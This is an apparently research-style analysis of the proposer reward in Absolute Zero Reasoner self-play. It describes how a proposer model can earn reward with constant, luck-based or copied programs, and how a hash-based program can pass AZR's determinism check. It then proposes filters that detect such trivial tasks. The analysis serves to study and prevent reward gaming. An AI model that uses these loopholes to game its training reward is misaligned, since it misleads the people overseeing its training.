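Even a function that is hard to reverse has easy targets. Rule 30 turns a row of zeros into a row of zeros, so if the proposer starts from that row, the solver can answer by copying the output. The definition of a one-way function requires it to be hard to reverse only when the input is chosen at random, and a language model doesn't choose inputs at random. If the model hashes the word "hello", a solver may well guess the word even if the hash function is strong.

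Liu and colleagues argue that a larger gap between the two directions can give the solver more to learn, but only up to a point. If the solver lacks the capacity to reverse the program, the right answers look like noise to it and learning stalls. They therefore recommend starting with small gaps and widening them as the solver improves. The verifier's results alone don't show how wide a gap is, since eight failed attempts at a hash function look the same as eight failed attempts at a task slightly too hard for the solver.

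## How the learnability reward scores easy, impossible and lucky tasks

AZR pays the proposer nothing for either of those tasks, and nothing for a task on which all eight attempts succeed. For anything in between, the reward is the share of attempts that fail:

proposer reward = 0 if the solve rate is 0 or 1, and 1 − solve rate otherwise

The proposer's reward is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts. Each further success lowers the reward by 0.125, so a task that the solver gets right seven times earns 0.125.

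Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward because they want it to reflect how much the model would improve by training on the task. They argue that tasks the solver always or never gets right teach it little, and that tasks it occasionally gets right teach it the most. They credit a similar reward to Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2018), who worked on asymmetric self-play, in which one agent sets tasks for another. But the formula uses only eight pass-or-fail results and doesn't measure improvement. Two tasks with the same number of passes therefore earn the same reward, however the solver reached its answers.

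### The expected reward

The same task can earn different rewards on different occasions, because the eight attempts vary. To find the average, let s be the probability that a single attempt at a given task succeeds. The attempts are independent samples from the same model with the same prompt, so the number of successes K follows a binomial distribution, and K/n averages s. The expected reward then takes three steps:

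1. If AZR paid 1 − K/n in every case, the expected reward would be 1 − s.
2. When every attempt succeeds, 1 − K/n is zero anyway, so the special rule for that case changes nothing.
3. When every attempt fails, 1 − K/n would be 1, but AZR pays 0. This happens with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, so the expected reward drops by that amount.

expected reward = (1 − s) − (1 − s)ⁿ

For n = 8, the formula gives these values:

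| Success probability s | Chance that all eight fail | Chance that all eight succeed | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0 | 92% | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | about 0 | 43% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 10% | about 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.125 | 34% | about 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 92% | about 0 | 0.07 |

The expected reward peaks where its derivative is zero, at s = 1 − (1/n)^(1/(n−1)). With eight attempts, the peak is at s ≈ 0.26, where the expected reward is 0.65.

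The expected reward favors very hard tasks over very easy ones. For easy tasks, the second term vanishes and the expected reward is the failure rate, 1 − s. For very hard tasks, it is roughly (n − 1)s, or 7s. A task that the solver gets right once in a hundred attempts therefore yields nearly seven times as much, on average, as one that it gets wrong once in a hundred. The very hard task usually yields nothing, but about 7% of the time exactly one of the eight attempts succeeds and the proposer receives 0.875.

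The number of attempts AZR uses to estimate the solve rate also affects which tasks get the highest expected reward. The expected reward peaks at a true solve rate of s = 0.37 with four attempts, 0.17 with sixteen and 0.06 with sixty-four. If AZR could measure s perfectly, the reward would be highest for tasks that the solver almost never gets right, but would drop to zero at s = 0. The reward favors moderately difficult tasks because the sample is small, which makes very hard tasks look impossible most of the time.

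A larger sample would also take a lot of computing time. *CompassPlay* (2026), which tests a different proposer reward in AZR's training loop, includes timings for the original reward on eight GPUs. Sampling the attempts and computing the proposer's reward took 72 of the 163 seconds in an average training step, while updating the model took 14.

### Constant programs, open and hidden

If a program returns 0 for every input, any input is a correct answer, so a solver that recognizes this fails only when it formats its answer incorrectly. If that happens once in a hundred attempts, the proposer's expected reward is 0.01.

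A reward close to zero still discourages the proposer, because AZR compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type. If other input-finding proposals earn 0.3 on average, a constant program scores well below that, and training makes the proposer less likely to write another. The learnability reward therefore penalises trivial tasks, including those where the solver can copy the target or find the answer written in the code, as long as the solver uses the shortcut reliably. If it copies the target of a sorting program in only a quarter of its attempts and fails in the rest, the task earns 0.75. But copying works every time, so training should teach the solver to do it more often, and the reward then shrinks.

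A constant is harder to spot in a program like this:

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = sum(n * n for n in numbers)
    for k in range(1, 40):
        total = (total * k + k) % 97
    return total * (total + 1) % 2
```

The last line multiplies a whole number by the next one. One of the two is always even, so the program always returns 0. A solver that misses this may trace several lists through thirty-nine rounds of arithmetic, but any list of whole numbers it submits will pass. It can fail only through a mistake, such as submitting a single number where the program needs a list, or by reaching AZR's 8,096-token limit before answering.

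If one attempt in ten goes wrong in this way, the expected reward is 0.10, ten times the reward for the openly constant program. The difference has nothing to do with finding inputs. The proposer could raise the reward further by making the code longer or more confusing, but only to a limited extent, because reaching the maximum of 0.65 would require slips to ruin about three quarters of the attempts at a task that accepts almost any input.

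Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that their proposer made code more complicated than necessary. They compared its programs with programs that the model wrote as an induction solver to do the same job, using a standard measure of how hard code is to follow. The proposer's programs scored 0.27 higher on average, which is a small gap because a single `if` adds at least one point. Complicated code can also still make a worthwhile task.

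The tasks became harder to solve as AZR training progressed. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, collected 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and had two 7-billion-parameter models, the original and a version trained with AZR, attempt each task eight times. Later tasks had lower solve rates and drew longer answers. Both changes are expected if the reward works, but solve rates would also fall if the proposer had learned to cause careless mistakes or to write tasks that depend on luck.

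### Success by luck

The next program has the opposite problem. Its output does depend on the input, but in a way that the solver can't follow:

```python
def f(x):
    for _ in range(50):
        x = (x * x + 12345) % 1000003
    return x % 4
```

To trace one input, the solver would have to square a six-digit number about fifty times without a mistake and without running any code. Working backwards is no easier. But the program can return only 0, 1, 2 or 3, and about a quarter of all whole numbers produce each output. If the target is 3 and the solver guesses an arbitrary whole number, its chance of success is about 0.25, and the expected learnability reward is 0.65, practically the maximum.

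An untraceable value modulo 3 earns 0.63, and any modulus from 3 to 8 earns more than 0.5, so the high reward isn't specific to 4. The reward is highest when a guess is right about one time in four, which corresponds to a target with about two bits of information.

This calculation assumes that the solver's guesses vary. If it always submits the number 1, the eight attempts all succeed or all fail, and the proposer gets no reward. AZR samples answers at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so some variation is likely, at least early in training. Chae and colleagues found that the entropy of AZR's outputs, a measure of how varied they are, fell during training. If the solver's guesses eventually settle on a few numbers, the proposer will get less reward from these tasks. But the entropy was measured over every token the model writes, so it is weak evidence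 about the final guesses.

The modulo-4 program has the same expected reward, 0.65, as a task on which the solver succeeds a quarter of the time because it can follow the code but often makes an error. *CompassPlay* makes the general objection that equally difficult tasks can differ in their value for training, and these two are an extreme case. With practice, the solver may raise its success rate on the second task from 0.25 to 0.9, which would lower the expected reward to 0.10. Practice doesn't help with the modulo-4 program, so its expected reward stays at 0.65 even though the solver can't learn from it.

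Lucky tasks are unlikely to teach the solver a particular bad habit. AZR trains the solver on one attempt per task, and a lucky answer gets the full reward of 1 even if the reasoning before it was invented. But invented reasoning is no more likely to get a lucky answer than careful reasoning, so the rewards and penalties should mostly cancel out over many such tasks. They still add noise to the updates, and lucky tasks take up places in the batch that useful ones could have filled.

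### Zero or a penalty

Published descriptions of AZR disagree about the proposer's reward for a valid task that the solver always or never solves. Zhao and colleagues' main formula gives zero. Chae and colleagues, who worked with the AZR codebase, also give zero, as does Wingard, whose team wrote its own code. According to *CompassPlay*, AZR's loop gives such tasks a fixed penalty, but the paper doesn't state the amount.

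Inoue and Tsuruoka (2026) put the penalty at −0.5 in *強化学習を用いた低リソースプログラミング言語におけるコード生成精度改善*, a Japanese study that applies AZR to less common programming languages. They are inconsistent, though, because they also write that the same formula gives a reward of zero for tasks that no attempt solved.

The −0.5 probably comes from a second formula in the AZR paper, which applies the solver's penalties to both roles. The formula gives −0.5 to a response that is "wrong but well-formatted", but it is unclear what "wrong" means for a proposer, because a program and an input that run without error aren't right or wrong in the way a solver's answer is. One natural reading is that a "wrong" proposal is a valid task with no learning value, which gives exactly the rule that Inoue and Tsuruoka print. Zhao and colleagues also write in an appendix that the proposer is "penalized" for unsolvable tasks, which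 could mean a negative reward or just a zero that falls below the average.

The rule Zhao and colleagues published gives a reward of zero, and the other descriptions don't change that. But Chae and colleagues and *CompassPlay* both built on AZR's loop and describe it differently, which leaves some doubt about what the code did in the training runs.

The practical difference is easy to calculate. With a penalty of c for tasks that all attempts or no attempts solve, the expected reward becomes

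(1 − s) − (1 − s)ⁿ − c[(1 − s)ⁿ + sⁿ]

For c = 0.5 and n = 8, the peak moves from s = 0.26 to s = 0.30, and its height drops from 0.65 to 0.61. The ends of the curve change much more. The openly constant program now earns −0.45, and the hidden constant with one slip in ten earns −0.12. The proposer loses reward on average whenever the solver succeeds more than about 86% of the time or less than about 6%. A penalty would therefore discourage constant programs more strongly, but it would also bring their reward closer to the −1 that AZR gives for invalid proposals. It would hardly reduce the reward for tasks that can be solved by luck, since the modulo-4 program still earns 0.60.

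### Aiming for a 50% solve rate

Another common rule rewards the proposer most when half of the attempts succeed. *R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025), another self-play system that starts without human-written training data, uses a reward of this kind. In the version that Chae and colleagues tested, the formula is

proposer reward = 1 − 2 × |solve rate − 0.5|

Four successes in eight attempts earn a reward of 1, and the reward falls evenly to zero on both sides. The table compares expected rewards under this rule and the two versions of AZR's rule, again with eight attempts.

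| Task | s | AZR with zero at the ends | AZR with −0.5 at the ends | 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open constant | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.45 | 0.02 |
| Hidden constant, one slip in ten | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| Untraceable value modulo 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Untraceable value modulo 4 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Untraceable value modulo 8 | 0.125 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Untraceable value modulo 100 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.39 | 0.02 |

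The highest expected reward under the 50% target is 0.73, because even at s = 0.5 the eight attempts split evenly only 27% of the time. The 50% target is no better than AZR's published rule as a defence against trivial tasks. It makes the modulo-4 program less attractive, but it makes a coin toss the best task, and a proposer can create one by replacing the 4 in the program with a 2. Slips on a hidden constant also earn the proposer twice as much as under the published rule.

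The solver learns by comparing its attempts at a task, and if they all have the same result, it can't tell from the comparison which answers were better. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is s(1 − s), where s is the solve rate. This is largest at s = 0.5, and Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which solve rates near one half gave strong training signals. AZR's rule already does fairly well by this measure. At the solve rate it rewards most, the variance is 0.19, about three quarters of the maximum of 0.25.

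Chae and colleagues put the 50% target into AZR's codebase and compared it with the original reward. They studied coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters but don't say in the text which size they used for this comparison. The new reward had little effect on entropy and lowered final validation accuracy by 2%. They infer that R-Zero's gains must come from other parts of that system, and that changing the reward's shape is not enough to improve AZR.

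The result is a reason to doubt that the 50% target helps, but it is weak evidence that the target does harm. *CompassPlay* trained AZR with its original reward from three random seeds, and the average mathematics score had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across the runs. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard deviation was 2.6 points. Each run's score was already an average over eleven checkpoints, so a difference of 2% at the end of training could easily be chance. A large effect would also have been surprising, because when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and not the proposer, their overall average fell by just 1.4 points.

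Inoue and Tsuruoka tried a different reward, which peaks at a 50% success rate, after they had trouble with tasks that were too hard. They used AZR to train a 3-billion-parameter coder model on Racket, a language with far less public code than Python. The model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose from 50.1% to 64.6%, but nearly all of the gain came in the first 64 steps. For almost the whole run, the solver failed nearly every valid input-finding and deduction task that the proposer wrote. When the solver fails every valid task, the tasks all earn the same reward, so the proposer can't learn which were closer to the right difficulty.

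To keep the supply of tasks growing, Inoue and Tsuruoka replaced the reward for valid tasks with

0.5 + 2 × solve rate × (1 − solve rate)

and kept −1 for invalid ones. This pays 1 at a solve rate of one half and 0.5 at either end. With the new reward from the start, the HumanEval score was only 41.6%, below that of the untrained model. Inoue and Tsuruoka think that paying for unsolved tasks left the solver with too few successes to learn from. When they used the original reward for 64 steps and then switched, the score was 66.5%, which is about three more problems than with the original reward throughout. On MBPP, a second set of programming problems, the late switch raised the score from 68.3% to 72.5%.

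These runs don't isolate the effect of the 50% peak, because the new formula also gives any valid task a reward of at least 0.5. A constant program therefore gets half of the maximum reward even if every attempt to solve it succeeds, whereas AZR's published rule would have given it a reward of zero.

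## Why proposers drift toward trivial programs

AZR can reinforce a constant program even when that program earns a reward of zero. Training reinforces any proposal that scores above the average for its role and task type, and a proposal that fails AZR's validity checks scores −1. If enough proposals are invalid, the average falls below zero.

### Trivial programs rarely fail

AZR's batches hold 64 proposals of each task type. Suppose 30 of the input-finding proposals in one batch are invalid, 20 are valid but trivial, and 14 are informative tasks that earn 0.5 each. The average reward is then (−30 + 0 + 7)/64 = −0.36. The table gives the advantages for both the published reward of zero and the penalty of −0.5 that some descriptions of AZR mention. These figures are calculated from the published rules for an invented batch, not measured.

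| Proposals | Number | Reward, trivial = 0 | Advantage | Reward, trivial = −0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 30 | −1 | −1.02 | −1 | −0.84 |
| Trivial | 20 | 0 | +0.57 | −0.5 | +0.03 |
| Informative | 14 | 0.5 | +1.37 | 0.5 | +1.75 |
| Average | | −0.36 | | −0.52 | |

With a reward of zero, the update clearly makes trivial programs more likely. The penalty removes most of this effect but not all, because −0.5 is still slightly above the new average of −0.52. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) presents a variant of AZR whose proposer writes only induction tasks. It describes a similar rule, which gives −1 for format errors and −0.5 for tasks whose solve rate falls outside a target band. However, the paper's pseudocode sends only tasks inside the band to the trainer, in which case neither penalty would affect the model.

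Informative tasks earn more than trivial ones in both versions, so the table alone doesn't explain a drift toward trivial programs. But an attempt at an informative task may fail. If all 30 invalid proposals were failed attempts at ambitious programs, then 44 attempts produced 14 informative tasks, and the average attempt earned (−30 + 7)/44 = −0.52. That is far below the zero for a trivial program, and slightly below −0.5.

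Let v be the probability that an ambitious program passes the checks. If a valid program earns 0.5 and an invalid one loses 1, the average attempt earns 0.5v − (1 − v), which is positive only when v is above two thirds. Long programs have more places for errors. If each line had a 3% chance of containing a fatal error, a two-line program would pass 94% of the time and a twenty-line program only 54%.

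This incentive should fade as the model learns to write valid programs. With 14 informative tasks worth 0.5 each, the average reward becomes positive once fewer than seven proposals are invalid, and training then discourages trivial tasks. In Wingard's reproduction, the proposer went through the first part of this process when it learned to format its proposals.

Impossible tasks also earn zero, so the same arithmetic favours them. When Inoue and Tsuruoka trained a model on Racket, the solver never solved most of the valid tasks. Whether a proposer ends up with trivial or impossible tasks may therefore depend on which valid programs it already tends to write. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that proposers favour familiar, cleanly structured tasks when they sample from their own most likely outputs without outside correction. The argument concerns domains where no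 program can check the answers, but it could apply to code too. Sorting a list, counting letters and checking for palindromes are standard programming exercises, and all three are many-to-one.

### Trivial tasks return through the buffer

AZR's buffers keep valid tasks regardless of the reward they earned, so trivial ones can build up quickly. The abduction buffer starts with 256 triplets. Suppose none of these is trivial and ten batches like the one above follow. They add 340 valid tasks, of which 200 are trivial, so trivial tasks make up a third of the buffer. If the proposer is given six examples drawn at random, two will be trivial on average, and at least one will be trivial 91% of the time.

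The solver would also train on these trivial tasks. If 30 proposals in a batch are invalid, AZR fills their places with old tasks from the buffer. About ten of those would be trivial, in addition to the 20 new ones, so nearly half of the solver's batch would be trivial. The solver's baseline is an average over the whole task type, so a correct answer to a constant program gets the same credit as a correct answer to a hard task. The update then reinforces whatever text came before the answer, even if the solver guessed without reasoning.

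It is less clear that trivial examples lead to more trivial proposals. The prompt's instruction to write something different could push the proposer away from them. The examples also seem to help overall. When Zhao and colleagues replaced them with a fixed prompt, their 7-billion-parameter base model's average score fell from 38.4 to 33.1 in mathematics and from 55.2 to 54.4 in coding. They suggest that the examples make the tasks more varied.

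How the system picks the examples may matter more. Zhao and colleagues also tried favouring recent tasks and "observed potential collapse", but they don't describe what collapsed or give any measurements. Favouring recent tasks would still strengthen the feedback, because older tasks would dilute the recent ones less. In the invented batch, 20 of the 34 valid tasks are trivial, so a proposer given six examples from only the latest batch would get three or four trivial ones.

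Favouring recent tasks isn't always harmful. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained models on output prediction and filled the solver's batches from a store of past tasks, with a bias toward recent ones. When the store accepted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without that check, it fell below 1% with every reward they used. But their bias applied to the tasks the solver practised on, whereas Zhao and colleagues were worried about a bias in the examples shown to the proposer. The check also wouldn't exclude constant programs. Pu and colleagues found that even the stable runs reached a ceiling, which they attribute to the proposer's limited ability to come up with new problems.

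### Returning an old program unchanged

Zhao and colleagues' abandoned experiment with building new programs out of old ones shows a more specific failure. For each abduction or deduction proposal, the system tossed a fair coin to decide between an ordinary program and a composite one. For a composite, it drew one to three earlier programs from the buffer, told the model to use them in a new program, and rejected any result that left one out. When the model just returned the old program's result, as it often did, the proposal might have looked like this:

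```python
def g(numbers):
    return sum(n * n for n in numbers) % 97

def f(numbers):
    return g(numbers)
```

The new program f uses g, so it meets the requirement. It will also pass the validity checks, because g passed them when it entered the buffer. The proposer may even earn the learnability reward a second time. If the solver succeeds on g in half of its attempts, it will do about as well on f, and the proposer earns about 0.5 without adding anything.

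Zhao and colleagues saw no significant benefit from composite programs. They suggest that a stricter version could run both programs and penalise proposals when the results are equal, though a proposer could avoid the penalty by adding 1 to the result. Copying can also be a problem under other rewards. *CompassPlay* computes its proposer reward using a fixed set of reference problems and keeps that set out of the proposer's prompts.

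Zhao and colleagues report that the proposer generated identity functions only in the composite variant of AZR, and even there the identity was just the outer step. Liu and colleagues cite the AZR paper more broadly, for a general tendency to generate "trivial identity-like problems (f(x)=x)". The only program in AZR that is literally f(x) = x is the seed example, which the researchers supplied.

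Liu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that proposals can deteriorate. They ran self-play on AZR's three task types. To estimate how much learnable structure the tasks contained at different stages, they trained a model on them and added up how much worse it predicted each piece of text at first sight than after training. The total is low if the tasks are too simple to teach the model much or if they look like noise to it. The total fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily. Liu and colleagues report that the solver got worse and that the patterns in the proposer's problems collapsed, but they don't describe the patterns or count the trivial programs.

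They also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on invalid proposals or the buffer. Training improves the solver, but the proposer may not improve as quickly. If the proposer falls behind, its tasks become too easy for the solver even though the programs haven't changed.

### A run in which the programs became simpler

Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, recorded the clearest case of programs becoming simpler. They ran AZR's loop for 200 steps on a 7-billion-parameter coder model, training only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. Over the run, the proposer's programs became shorter and less deeply nested, with fewer branches and variables. The solver came to solve nearly every task of all three types, including input-finding. The entropy of the model's outputs fell almost to zero, and its average response shrank to about 250 tokens.

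They print three programs from this run. One from step 5 checks whether a string is a palindrome, one from step 50 removes the vowels from a string, and one from step 100 reads:

```python
def f(number: int) -> int:
    return number * 3
```

The contrast exaggerates the decline, because the first two examples had median complexity for their steps, while the last was the most trivial that Creus Castanyer and colleagues found at step 100.

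The examples also show that a program can be simple without making the input-finding task trivial. A solver that had to find an input for the palindrome checker could guess, since "a" produces True and "ab" produces False. For the program that removes vowels, it could copy the target, which has no vowels to remove. But tripling a whole number is one-to-one, so the solver would have to divide the target by 3. By the usual measures of code complexity, the tripling program is the simplest of the three, yet it is the only one that requires the solver to reverse a computation. The run therefore shows a drift toward easy programs, which need not be many-to-one.

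In principle, AZR's reward should strongly discourage this drift, because the proposer gets no reward when the solver always succeeds. Suppose 63 of the 64 proposals in a batch are trivial and get zero reward, and one is informative. The informative proposal's advantage is √63, or about 7.9, however small its reward, because the other rewards are all equal. Training would make similar tasks much more likely. But if all 64 are trivial, every advantage is zero and the proposer learns nothing from the batch. If a few are invalid and the rest trivial, the proposer learns only to avoid invalid programs. The model can therefore keep proposing trivial tasks for as long as it almost never writes an informative one, and informative tasks are likely to stay rare because a model whose entropy is near zero rarely writes anything unexpected.

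Creus Castanyer and colleagues blame the collapse into trivial tasks on having one model both write the tasks and determine their difficulty. They think the model ends up with tasks that it can reliably write in a valid format and reliably solve. They tested this by giving the proposer and the solver separate adapters while keeping the same reward formula, and even a single pair avoided the collapse. This suggests that the formula alone doesn't cause it. The comparison is imperfect because a pair of adapters has twice as many trained weights as one and receives twice as many updates in total.

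Sharing weights could do harm by speeding up the loss of variety. When Chae and colleagues stopped training a 3-billion-parameter model as a proposer and trained it only as a solver, its entropy stayed higher than in ordinary AZR. They think the difference comes from updating the same weights for both roles.

### Evidence that proposals became harder

Other runs of the same loop moved away from trivial programs. Zhao and colleagues measured the programs that their 7-billion-parameter base model proposed during training. Two code complexity scores rose, as did the variety of outputs and the average number of edits needed to turn the example programs into the new one.

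The score for output variety is the most relevant to input-finding. For each task it is 1 − p, where p is the share of past outputs that equal the task's output. If half of all past outputs were True, a new task with the output True would score 0.5. Many true-or-false programs, or many programs that return 0, would have lowered the average. But constant programs that each return a different constant would score close to 1, so the measure can't rule out constant programs. The complexity scores can't either, since AZR's matrix puzzle is long and complicated but ignores most of its input.

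The falling solve rates on Chae and colleagues' 800 deduction tasks also suggest that the proposals got harder. The same two models answered the early and late tasks, so the fall must come from the tasks, not a change in the solver. The fall also makes it unlikely that the deduction proposals turned into openly constant programs or copies of their input, because the models could have predicted those outputs easily and solve rates would have risen.

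However, none of the 800 tasks asked for an input, and for some programs, like the matrix puzzle, predicting the output is much harder than finding an input. The same model proposes both kinds of task from similar prompts, so the programs in input-finding tasks probably became more complicated too. But AZR keeps separate buffers and separate reward averages for the two task types, and more complicated programs didn't necessarily make inputs harder to find.

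The fall in entropy that Chae and colleagues observed is compatible with harder tasks. Entropy stayed higher when the model was proposing than when it was solving, and small uncertainties about each token add up over a whole program. If a program takes 200 tokens and the average entropy is 0.1 bits per token, the total is 20 bits, equivalent to choosing among about a million equally likely programs. At 0.01 bits per token, the total is 2 bits, equivalent to choosing among four. A moderate fall in entropy is therefore weak evidence that the tasks have become repetitive, but a fall almost to zero, as in the run by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, is a bad sign.

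The training setup may explain why the runs differ. Zhao and colleagues updated all of the model's weights with a learning rate of 0.000001 and added a small entropy bonus. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained an adapter with a learning rate of 0.00005 and don't list an entropy bonus. Adapters usually need higher learning rates, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. No published experiment varies these settings one at a time. Chae and colleagues used coder models from the same family as the one that collapsed, so the choice of model is probably not the whole explanation.

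### No count of many-to-one programs

None of these studies reports how many of the proposed input-finding tasks used constant programs, or programs that return the target for a large share of inputs. Solve rates don't reveal this number, because a solver that always succeeds may have become good at a demanding task. Code complexity doesn't reveal it either, as the palindrome checker and the matrix puzzle show. The matrix puzzle is a single printed example, so it doesn't show how common such programs were.

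Counting trivial programs would take little compute compared with training. Zhao and colleagues released their code, models and logs. A researcher with a set of proposed programs could run each one on a few hundred other inputs and record how often it returns the target output.

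## Filters that detect trivial tasks before training

AZR runs each proposed program on only one input, the proposer's own. Running it on a few other inputs during training would catch many trivial tasks before they reached the solver or the buffer. Haluptzok and colleagues did something similar with generated puzzles in 2022, and other checks are easy to write. But a filter can throw away useful tasks, and two of AZR's abandoned experiments suggest that cleaning up proposals can do harm.

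### AZR's own checks

A program and its input must pass three checks to enter AZR's abduction buffer:

1. Python runs the program on the input, and the program must return something without raising an error.
2. The program must not use any of fifteen forbidden modules and functions, such as those for random numbers, dates and starting other programs.
3. Python runs the program twice on the same input, and the two outputs must match.

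A constant program passes all three checks. They ensure that the verifier can grade a task, but not that solving it requires any reasoning.

The list of forbidden modules does help with tasks that are too hard, because it includes two hashing modules, `hashlib` and `bcrypt`. Banning them removes the easiest way to write a task that no solver can do, which is to hash an unusual string in one line. A proposer can still write its own scrambling function with ordinary arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues describe the list as protection against programs that might damage the Python environment. Hashing doesn't do that, so they may have had another reason for banning these two modules.

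The third check can miss programs that use Python's built-in `hash` function, which isn't on the list. For a given piece of text, `hash` returns the same value until Python restarts, then usually a different one. AZR's printed code makes both calls in the same session, so a program that returns `hash(word) % 4` passes. If Python restarts before the verifier checks an answer, any word the solver submits has a one-in-four chance of matching the target, which is close to the solve rate that earns AZR's proposer the highest reward. Haluptzok and colleagues prevented this in their own pipeline by fixing Python's hash seed.

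*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes a related loophole in ACES, a system for generating hard puzzles. ACES rates a puzzle as harder the less often a solver succeeds in 50 attempts, so a puzzle that returned True at random one time in fifty would be rated extremely hard. Pourcel and colleagues never saw a model write such a puzzle. Running each accepted answer a second time would catch nearly all of them, since the chance of a second True is 2%.

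### Testing a fixed list of simple inputs

Each puzzle in Haluptzok and colleagues' work is a function that declares the type of its input, and solving it means finding an input that makes it return True. To filter out trivial puzzles, they run each one on a fixed list of inputs for its declared type and discard the puzzle if any of them solves it.

| Type of input | Inputs tried | Number |
|---|---|---|
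| Whole number | Every integer from −10 to 100 | 111 |
| Decimal number | 0, ±0.1, ±0.5, ±1, ±2, ±10, ±100 | 13 |
| String | "cat", "dog", "foo", "bar", "baz", "aa", "ab" and a space | 8 |
| List of whole numbers | Up to three items from −3 to 3 | 400 |
| List of decimal numbers | Up to three items from −1, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 | 400 |
| List of strings | Up to three items from "a", "b", "foo", "bar" and "baz" | 156 |
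| List of Booleans | Up to three items, each True or False | 15 |

The numbers for lists assume that order matters and items can repeat. Haluptzok and colleagues treat every puzzle whose input is a single Boolean as trivial because a solver can always try both values, so the test doesn't need to run anything for these puzzles.

One of the five example puzzles in their solver's prompt asks for a list of two whole numbers that add up to 3. The lists [0, 3], [1, 2], [2, 1] and [3, 0] all work and are among the 400 that the test tries, so the test would discard this puzzle if a model generated it.

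The test can miss trivial puzzles. One puzzle from one of their smaller models removes spaces and some brackets from a string and returns True if what is left contains the digit 5. The string "5" solves it, but the puzzle passes the test because none of the eight test strings contains a digit.

The test also seems to have been less thorough in practice than described. Haluptzok and colleagues print a few puzzles from their finished datasets, and the test should have discarded at least two of them because "cat" solves them. One is the puzzle that checks whether every character of a string occurs in that string, and the other accepts any string without a line break.

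The first round of filtering removed about half of the generated puzzles, including trivial ones, duplicates, code that Python couldn't parse and puzzles with invalid type declarations. Fewer than 1% were duplicates, but Haluptzok and colleagues don't report how many were trivial. They then had the model attempt each remaining puzzle 128 times and kept every puzzle it solved at least once. When a puzzle had more than eight correct solutions, they trained on the eight shortest, which probably favours shortcuts.

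The test can also be used on input-finding tasks if it compares each result with the target output instead of True. But it would reject some good tasks. Suppose a program returns n³ − n and the target is 970,200. The answer, 99, is on the list, so the test would discard the task. Yet only one of the 111 integers works, and a solver that doesn't try them all has to estimate a cube root. Counting how many of the inputs work would be better than discarding a task as soon as one does.

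A proposer in a self-play system could also learn to get around a fixed list of trivial answers. If AZR gave −1 to every proposal that failed the test, training would favour tasks whose answers lie just outside the list, such as 101 or a four-item list. This was less of a concern for Haluptzok and colleagues, because they ran only one or two rounds of generation and never rewarded a model for passing the test.

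### Running the program on other inputs

Random inputs are harder to anticipate. The following sketch combines them with two other checks, one that submits the target as the answer and one that asks a solver to guess without seeing the program:

```python
def looks_trivial(p, i, o, solver):
    # Does copying the target work?
    if run(p, o) == o:
        return True

    # Try 300 random inputs of the same type, leaving out crashes
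    outputs = run_all(p, random_inputs(like=i, count=300))

    # Does the program always return the same thing?
    if len(distinct(outputs + [o])) == 1:
        return True

    # Do random inputs often hit the target?
    if outputs.count(o) > 0.05 * len(outputs):
        return True

    # Can a solver hit the target without seeing the program?
    guesses = [solver(o, type_of(i)) for _ in range(60)]
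    return run_all(p, guesses).count(o) > 0.05 * 60
```

These checks are proposals, and the 5% threshold is only an example. AZR, ACES and the pipeline of Haluptzok and colleagues don't include any of them, although the fixed list is similar to the random inputs.

**Copying the target.** This check runs the program once with the target output as its input, and rejects the task if the program returns the target. It catches every program that leaves its own outputs unchanged, including AZR's seed example. False alarms are unlikely, because copying does solve every task it rejects. If a program takes several arguments, the check would have to try the target in each position and fill the others with simple values.

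**Counting distinct outputs.** A program that returns the same output for 300 varied inputs is almost certainly constant, however complicated its code. The sketch adds the target to the list of outputs before counting, which matters for programs that nearly always return the same output. For example, Zhao and colleagues' sum-and-product program returns False for nearly every pair of numbers. If the target is True, 300 random pairs will probably all give False, and the check would reject a demanding task if the target weren't in the list.

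The result of the check also depends on how the inputs vary. In AZR's matrix puzzle, only the length of the list affects the output, so the program looks nontrivial when the check tries lists of different lengths. If the check kept the length at twenty and changed only the items, it would find a single output. A more careful version would therefore change one feature of the proposer's input at a time.

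AZR already collects some of the data for this check, because the proposer writes several inputs for an existing program whenever it creates an induction task. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the ten inputs produce seven different outputs, and three of the inputs produce 7. If all ten outputs were the same, the system could remove the program from the abduction buffer without running it on more inputs.

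**Estimating the guess rate.** The share of random inputs that hit the target is an estimate of the guess rate g. Even if there are no hits, the result puts a limit on g. The chance that m independent draws all miss is (1 − g)ᵐ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for g gives

g = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

If 300 draws all miss, g is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 draws. Only draws that run without an error should count. If 290 of the 300 crash because the program needs a particular kind of input, only ten count, and if those all miss, the limit is about 26%.

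A filter that tries random strings would catch the puzzle about the digit 5. A string of ten random keyboard characters contains a 5 about 10% of the time, so about 30 out of 300 strings would contain one.

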